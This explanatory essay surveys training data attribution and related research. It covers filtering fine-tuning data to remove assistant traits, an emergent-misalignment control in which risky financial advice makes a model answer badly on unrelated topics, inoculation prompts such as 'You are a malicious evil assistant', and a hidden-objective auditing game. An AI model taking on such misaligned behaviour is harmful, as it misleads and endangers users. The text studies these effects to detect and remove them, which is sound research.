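Refusal was the exception. Filtering reduced it, and adding the top-ranked refusal examples restored it in a model otherwise fine-tuned only on coding problems. The second result is strong evidence that those examples teach refusal, because coding problems alone had not increased it.

The coding-only model also showed the other six behaviours, although formatting and validating feelings were less prominent. Solving a coding problem requires no political opinion, yet training on coding problems alone can produce a liberal lean, so removing the most political documents was unlikely to eliminate it.

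### A test with a known culprit

One explanation for the failures is that the attribution methods don't work. Rosser and Lee tested this with *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, then used each method to remove half of the mixture. The judge's instructions differed from those in the main experiment only in the description of the behaviour.

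| Removal by | Finance examples remaining | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| Random choice | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activation shift | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Judge | 163 | 0% |
| Known source | 0 | 0% |

The judge and the probe clearly worked. EK-FAC barely did better than removing examples at random, although it removed more of the finance examples than the activation method did. Either the activation method found more harmful examples or one of the two training runs was unusual, but with only one run per method, there is no way to tell which.

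This control was also much easier than the main experiment. Half the data was bad and came from one recognisable source, so a judge that could spot financial advice would have succeeded. The control does not show that the judge could find a habit that appears in 0.2% of documents. In the main experiment, the judge had instructions to ignore a document's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference and hedging, so it might have missed some documents containing the exact phrase. Deleting every document that contains the phrase would be a simpler test.

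### A persona, or many weak lessons?

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. One is that fine-tuning teaches these behaviours through faint signals spread over nearly all the examples. They favour the other, that the model already had one or more assistant *personas* before fine-tuning. Traits such as formatting, balance and a liberal lean occur together in a persona, so training on any of them strengthens the rest.

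Under the persona explanation, the problem of correlated features applies to behaviours as well as inputs. If the model has learned that certain traits belong to the same kind of author, a coding answer in that author's style is evidence for all of those traits. The fine-tuning examples are then partly redundant, so removing a quarter of them still leaves ample evidence for the traits.

Several results support the idea that mid-training had already built the persona. The mid-training data included instruction-following examples from Tulu 3, a collection also used in the fine-tuning set. Starting the earlier model's reasoning with the word "Okay" moved most of the behaviours towards their fine-tuned level, and some reached it, but refusal did not increase at all. The researchers also repeated parts of the experiment on a model without mid-training. Filtering then worked somewhat better, especially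 for validating feelings, and narrow fine-tuning reproduced less of the full model's behaviour. Both changes would be expected if mid-training had built the persona.

Filtering did not stop the main model from validating feelings, even though another test suggested that fine-tuning had taught this behaviour, as it had taught refusal. The measurements are also rough. Only 49% of the fine-tuned model's answers passed a basic test of usefulness as an assistant's reply, compared with 14.5% before fine-tuning and 98% for the published model. Some of the apparent increase in a trait may therefore come from the model giving usable answers more often.

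Replies to the post raised further doubts. The researchers had removed bold formatting from the training data and found no change in how often the model used bold. A reader who quickly repeated the experiment reported that the edit did help when it covered the right documents and not only the coding ones. In this replication, the model already used bold in 69% of answers before fine-tuning, compared with 29% in the original, and the reader warned that the questions might differ and that the replication could be wrong. Another reply combined the two explanations, suggesting that the cues that bring out a persona may themselves be spread through the text in ways nobody can recognise.

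Traits can pass through data that shows no sign of them. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that neither filtering nor paraphrasing removed much of the effect. Work on emergent misalignment suggests that context matters too. In *how hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, adding "You are a malicious evil assistant" to the training prompts significantly reduces the spread of bad behaviour. This fits the persona account, in which training changes the model's default character less when the instruction already explains the bad answers.

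A team at Google DeepMind reports that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. This finding is compatible with either explanation because it does not separate the effects of pretraining from those of supervised fine-tuning.

### When removal works, and when rewriting works better

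Removing training examples can work when no earlier training stage has taught the behaviour. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on Wikipedia and tested them on 15 points of grammar, with pairs of sentences in which only one was correct. For each point, they set aside the sentences that contained the construction, removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences (about 2.5% of the data), and retrained the models.

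Removing the evidence for a point of grammar lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This held for all 15 points of grammar and all five starting models, with a median extra loss of about 12 percentage points. Accuracy fell by a median of 11.4 percentage points on the point of grammar whose evidence was removed, but by only 0.3 on the others. The largest losses were generally on points of grammar that the models had not learned robustly in the first place, where a small change in the data might matter most.

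This is some evidence that influence scores can be useful, and it is consistent with the idea that the behaviours in Rosser and Lee's experiments were hard to remove because the model had already acquired them. But the experiments also differ in model size, amount of data removed and kind of behaviour, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, give another reason not to dismiss the rankings. They studied whether models decline questions that have no reliable answer. In four language models, they used EK-FAC to choose 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Keeping the prompts but rewriting the responses so that they either declined or answered changed the models' behaviour much more. It also had a larger effect than rewriting randomly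 chosen examples.

The comparison with random examples shows that the ranking identified useful examples to rewrite, but not that their original answers caused the behaviour, because rewriting an answer adds new training content as well as removing the old. The deletion results are consistent with Rosser and Lee. A developer who wants to change a behaviour may do better to rewrite examples than to search for the ones that caused it.

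### Do the scores find the right examples?

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on cases where they knew which training data mattered. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or stated a particular fact. They kept only test cases that the full model got right and the model trained without those sentences got wrong. Then they ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced the right answer than the wrong one, and counted how many of the top ten contained the construction or fact.

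The best method's share of hits was 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", about 51% for two other constructions and 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". BM25 scored perfectly on the reflexive pronouns, since it only has to match the word. Ignoring the Hessian gave the worst results throughout, as the two-feature example suggests.

For facts, the share was at most 35%. In the model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which scored highly partly because the method adjusts for the size of each example's gradient. Sentences about Paris alone may score highly because they help the model learn the fact, by making "Paris" a more likely answer, or because they share a word with the query. The score doesn't distinguish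 these cases, so anyone using it to find a fact's source would often reach the wrong document.

Removing the sentences did not always remove the fact either. The Wikipedia model got roughly 660 of the facts its data supported right, and the model trained without the relevant sentences got only 261 of these wrong. Missed sentences and lucky guesses could explain some of the rest, but redundancy could too.

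Attribution methods also disagree with one another. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods use gradients, the model's activations, a separate text-embedding model or shared words. Rankings from methods of the same kind agreed moderately, but rankings based on gradients had almost no correlation with those based on embeddings. The paper also tested how accurately one method's scores predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods were of the same kind. An auditor who changed methods could therefore blame different documents for the same output.

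Benchmark results have not shown which method to trust. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that BM25 beats gradient methods on some tests of finding known sources and loses on others. Checking the methods by retraining gives noisy results, because two runs on the same data can differ as much as runs with and without a few examples.

### Using attribution to choose training data

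A developer might also use attribution to decide what the next model should learn from, which quality filters do only indirectly. Matlin and colleagues argue for this, but warn against simply giving more weight to the examples that most influenced the last model. Text that helped form an ability may be redundant once the model has it, and other text may become useful later in training even if it had no effect early on. They propose looking for a property the influential examples share, then testing on new data whether selecting for that property helps.

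Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to trace toxic output in a language model with 160 million parameters. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model's predictions 21% worse on a standard measure. The document scores had mixed toxic passages with common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. When the researchers corrected for this and penalised only about 2% of tokens during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10 without much harm to fluency.

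The example suggests that the choice of unit can matter more than the choice of scoring method, since selecting a whole document for one toxic phrase also selects the rest of its text. It doesn't show whether attribution was worth the compute, because a simple classifier for toxic words might have found many of the same tokens. Matlin and colleagues accept that their position fails if selectors that use less compute do as well within the same total budget.

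### Models with attribution built in

Another option is to design the model so that its predictions can be traced to training text. *Prototype Language Models* does this by changing the last stage of the network. The model stores thousands of learned vectors called *prototypes*, and training pulls each one towards a cluster of similar training passages. To predict a token, the model activates a small set of prototypes and adds up their contributions, plus a remainder that the prototypes do not explain. A user can see which prototypes made a word more likely and read the training passages near them.

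Each training passage activates only a few prototypes, so the model's builders can store a short record for each passage and calculate influence scores from these records. Calculating scores this way was about 470 times faster than using EK-FAC on the same hardware, and the two methods' rankings overlapped substantially. For prototype models with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters, average accuracy on standard tests was at most 2.5 percentage points below that of ordinary models with the same training.

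The scores are fast to compute because they measure only how a passage would change the prototypes while everything before them stays fixed. They omit whatever the rest of the network learned from the passage. Agreement with EK-FAC is also weak evidence that the scores are accurate, given how EK-FAC performed in Rosser and Lee's control. In a model that handled images, if a prototype were near pictures of cows on grass, it would still be unclear whether it stood for the cows or the grass.

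Madsen and colleagues built a larger model, Steerling-8B, that passes its predictions through labelled concepts. This required using software to label over a trillion tokens with more than 33,000 concepts. The concept layer makes up 4% of the parameters, and the model's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similar open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Because of that difference in compute, it is hard to tell how much interpretability reduces performance, but in smaller matched experiments the reduction was small and did not grow with scale.

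Steerling-8B uses concepts, but not training examples, to compute each prediction, so it relies on the similarity search described earlier to find sources for an output. If the training text contained two copies of a passage, both would appear at the top of the results, even if removing either one would not change the output.

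## What can be done when the training data is undisclosed?

Removing examples and retraining, estimating their influence, and searching for similar passages all require the training set, which outsiders who examine the most widely used models do not have. Developers publish more about their data in late 2026 than a year earlier, mainly because new laws require it, but they still rarely publish counts showing which features occurred together.

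### What the leading developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), the latest edition of the index, scored 13 companies on 100 disclosures about their main models. Twelve concern how a company acquired its data. Five concern the data's properties: its size, its language mix, its subject mix, whether outsiders can access it, and whether anyone could recreate it from the description.

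| Company | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 31% | 15% |

Five companies scored points for data properties, and all five disclosed the size of their data. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta earned no other points in this category, so at most two companies, IBM and perhaps Writer, described their mix of subject areas. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its model.

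The average score for all 100 disclosures fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes to the questions, since 55 were new and several others were stricter than before.

A model that anyone can download may still have undisclosed training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

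Since 1 January 2026, a California law has required developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data in 12 categories (Goodwin, *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect*, 2026). Orr, in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026), describes the early summaries as vague. OpenAI's summary lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from human labellers and users, which would describe nearly any large language model.

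### The European template

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain, for every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning:

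- the size of the data for each type of content, chosen from three very broad ranges
- the names of large public datasets, and a general description of private ones
- the crawlers (programs that collect web pages) and the period of collection
- the internet domains that supplied the most text, covering the top 10% by size, or fewer for small companies
- whether the provider used data from its users or text generated by other models
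- the steps taken to respect copyright and remove illegal content

The Commission says providers need not disclose the exact mix of their data sources. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises this because the group had proposed precise figures for size and composition. Maynard's *EU AI Act training transparency* points out that a provider that trained mostly on licensed data ticks the same box as one that used a single licensed dataset.

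The summary would therefore not reveal a correlation. Even if the developer of the merged hospital model published more than the template requires, reporting 1,000 scans from each hospital and 900 diseased and 1,100 healthy patients overall, the correlation between hospital and disease could be anything from −0.90 to 0.90. It is 0.70 if hospital B supplied 800 of the diseased patients and 0 if each hospital supplied 450. Readers would need the numbers of diseased and healthy patients from each hospital to calculate it.

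A summary of the training data can still help someone form a suspicion. If it names public datasets, an outsider can download them and count the examples in each group, as Compton and colleagues did with chest X-rays. The counts will be approximate, because the developer may have filtered the datasets or used only part of them.

The EU's AI Office began enforcing AI Act rules on 2 August 2026. It can request documents, obtain access to models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It may check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check individual works. Providers otherwise report on themselves. Their employees can report violations through the AI Office's whistleblower tool, according to the European Commission's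 *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The law has led developers to publish many more summaries of their training data. In January 2026, an exhaustive search by Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found only five (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). By December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80, along with 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none. The lab grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness to people with rights over the data. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, Google's Gemini 3 Pro C+ and C, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 C and D+. The best grades went to small European projects such as Pleias and Apertus.

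These grades measure how well a provider completed the form, and a provider could complete it perfectly without disclosing the training data mix. The list of missing summaries also includes several of IBM's newer Granite models, although IBM had the highest score in the transparency index.

### Why developers withhold data

Copyright is one reason companies don't disclose their training data, since a detailed list of sources would help future plaintiffs. Wan and colleagues note that lawsuits give companies an incentive to say little, and Anthropic has paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case.

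Developers also withhold information about training data for competitive reasons. xAI challenged the California law, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets and compels speech. A federal court rejected the challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing. The European Commission partly accepts the trade secrets argument. It designed the template to keep the details of providers' data curation confidential, and those are the details that people interpreting a model would most want.

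Developers also have to consider privacy, since publishing a web-scale training set would republish any personal information in it. The UK's data protection regulator found that many developers do not sufficiently understand whether their training sets include personal data, according to National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model*.

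Researchers reply that without the data, nobody can reproduce a result or tell whether a model has already seen the test questions. Biderman and colleagues argue that studying a finished model can at best show what it does with an input. They add that explaining why it developed that behaviour requires studying its training. IBM's scores also show that a company can disclose its data and stay in business, though IBM sells mainly to other businesses and may face different pressures.

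The developers' reasons for withholding the training text apply less strongly to counts of the terms in it. A developer could report how many training documents contain two given terms without releasing any of the documents. A service that provided these counts would need limits, because searching for a long exact sentence would reveal whether a particular book was in the data. Counts for short terms would still be enough to answer many questions about interpretation, but neither the EU template nor the California law requires developers to provide them.

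Orr doubts that more detailed lists would be enough, because they do not explain why developers chose their sources or how their crawlers decide which pages to visit. Those explanations matter for holding a company to account, but the counts that result from these choices matter more for interpreting a model.

### What open data makes possible

In 2023, the research group EleutherAI released Pythia, a suite of 16 language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, for this kind of study. EleutherAI trained the models on public text in the same order and published 154 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of each one. Researchers can therefore find out what text a model had been trained on by any checkpoint and resume training from there with different data. In one experiment, the Pythia team resumed training from a late checkpoint, with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones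 in the remaining text. This reduced the models' measured gender bias.

Because the order of the training text was known, researchers could also test whether models memorise text from late in training more often than text from early on. The Pythia team expected this, but their first experiments found no effect of order. Later work with better methods found one.

The Allen Institute for AI released OLMo 3 in November 2025 with data and checkpoints for each training stage, from pretraining on about 6 trillion tokens to fine-tuning. Rosser and Lee used these when they looked to mid-training for the source of behaviors that remained after their filtering.

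Knowing the training data is not enough to predict a model's behaviour. For example, a developer may want an image generator to draw women in some profession as often as they hold that job. Biderman and colleagues report that matching this rate in the training data does not ensure that result, and that no current training method does. They cite evidence from classifiers that models exaggerate a bias mainly when a person's group is easier to recognise than the answer, just as the scanner was easier to recognise than the disease in the hospital example.

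### Matching output to training text

The Allen Institute also offers OLMoTrace, a tool that finds passages in the training data that match a model's answer word for word. Its index sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow. A program can then find any phrase by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search, which takes about 42 steps for the 4.6 trillion tokens covered by the version released in 2025.

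The search has four steps:

1. It finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data and cannot be extended without losing the match. Stretches may not begin in the middle of a word or run past the end of a sentence.
2. It scores each stretch by multiplying together the frequencies of its tokens, and keeps those with the lowest scores, which are the long and unusual ones. An answer of 400 tokens keeps 20.
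3. It retrieves up to ten training documents for each remaining stretch.
4. It ranks the documents by the words they share with the prompt and the whole answer.

A match between the model's answer and a training document shows that the words were available to the model, which is useful for checking where a false claim might have come from. It does not show that the document caused the answer, and the tool's developers warn users against reading it that way. The search uses only the text of the answer, not the model, so it would return the same documents if a person had typed that answer.

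The model might also have written the sentence without the matching document, because it could have learned the same thing from other documents. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that many apparent cases of memorising a text after a single reading are reconstructions of templates or common phrases. The search can also miss the documents a model did learn from. If it learned a fact from a hundred paraphrases, it's possible that none of them shares a long phrase with the answer.

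### Standing in for the missing data

Someone without the training set can use a public corpus instead. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggests that developers all pretrain on essentially the same public text. If so, counts from Common Crawl or OLMo's data should be roughly right for common facts and word pairs. They will be less reliable for anything filtering changes, such as the word associations that differed between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu. A public corpus also lacks the licensed text, user conversations and fine-tuning data, which may matter most for a chatbot's manner.

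Training data attribution works better with a substitute for the model than with a substitute for the data. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained substitute models on the same data as a hidden target model. When a substitute had the same general architecture as the target, its attribution scores approximated the target's well, even if the two models differed in size. Scores from untrained models were also somewhat informative. The method failed when the substitute had the wrong architecture, even if it could learn from the target's answers.

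All these experiments assume full access to the training set, because attribution scores individual examples and is barely defined without them. Zhang and colleagues defend this assumption partly by citing new transparency laws. The EU template does not support the assumption, since it requires the names of datasets and domains but not the examples themselves.

Another option is to sample text from the model itself, as FaithfulSAE does to fit dictionaries. This is most useful for finding material that the model produces readily. Absence from the samples is much weaker evidence than presence, because rare material is easy to miss. If a model writes a certain combination in one of every 100,000 samples, it takes about 300,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The frequencies in the samples may also differ from those in the training data, because models can exaggerate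 a bias and later training changes what they write. Frequency estimates from a model's internal representations are similarly rough.

### Was this text in the training set?

*Membership inference* is a way to test whether a particular text was in a model's training set. The simplest method is to measure how well the model predicts the text and guess that it was included if the loss is unusually low. Better methods compare that loss with another model's loss on the same text, or with the same model's loss on slightly altered copies, because some texts are easy to predict even if a model hasn't seen them.

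Membership inference attacks, which test whether a document was in a model's training data, work poorly on large language models. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Duan and others, in which attacks on the Pythia models barely did better than guessing. The models were trained on most of their text only about once, so a single document had little effect on them. It is also unclear whether an article outside the training data should count as a member if it shares many sentences with one in the training data.

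Duan and colleagues found that some earlier successes came from detecting a text's age rather than its presence in the training data. The texts known to be in the training data were older than the texts used for comparison.

Weak evidence from single documents can add up over a collection. Suppose a randomly chosen seen document outscores a randomly chosen unseen one 55% of the time. If the scores are normally distributed, seen documents score about 0.18 standard deviations higher on average, and about 570 documents of each kind would make that difference three times its standard error. The seen and unseen documents would have to be alike in every other respect, including age. Even then, the test would show only that the developer used the collection, not how much of it the developer used or what occurred together in the rest of the data.

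### Breaking the suspected correlation

The most informative substitute is to test the model on inputs where the suspected features no longer occur together. An auditor of the merged hospital model could collect equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients from each hospital and record how often the model reports disease. With the accuracies calculated earlier, the results would be:

| | Diseased | Healthy |
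|---|---|---|
| **Hospital A** | 46% | 2% |
| **Hospital B** | 95% | 38% |

On average, having the disease raises the rate by about 50 percentage points, and coming from hospital B raises it by about 42. Without seeing any training scans, the auditor has shown that the model relies heavily on the hospital. The result does not show how the model learned this, but it is enough to decide against using the model at a third hospital.

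Tests of this kind have also exposed shortcuts in models that process language. In 2019 McCoy and colleagues examined models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models did well on ordinary test data but often accepted a conclusion merely because it reused the words of the first sentence, such as concluding "The doctor paid the actor" from "The doctor was paid by the actor".

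Someone must suspect a correlation before testing it, and even 100 features form 4,950 possible pairs. Looking through the training data is one of the best ways to find correlations worth testing. In the auditing game with a hidden objective, the three teams that succeeded had access to both the data and the weights. Artificial inputs also reintroduce the extrapolation problem, so real examples of the rare combinations are better where they exist.

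### What each method needs to know

The table gives the minimum knowledge of the data that each method requires, and a conclusion that is unsafe without it.

| Method | Minimum knowledge of the data | Unsafe conclusion without it |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance and marginal Shapley scores | Which combinations of feature values occurred in training | "The model relies on this feature for realistic inputs" |
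| Conditional Shapley scores | How the features vary together | Any score, because a different correlation gives a different score |
| Attribution maps | Which visible properties accompanied each answer, and examples that contain them | "The maps look normal, so there is no shortcut" |
| Probes | What else differs between the probe's two sets of examples, and whether the model ever saw the property separately | "The model represents this property" |
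| Sparse autoencoders | What the fitting text contains, and what occurs together in it | "This latent stands for one feature", or "the model lacks this feature" |
| Training data attribution | The examples themselves, including those from earlier stages | "This example caused the behaviour" |
| Tests with the correlation broken | None, but the tester needs a suspect | "The model has no other shortcuts" |

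An analyst who cannot see a model's training data can still find some errors by balancing a probe's examples or fitting a second dictionary to different text. Neither step can separate two features that the model never learned to distinguish. If a probe responds to both, the analyst would need counts from the training data to know whether that data gave the model any signal for distinguishing them.
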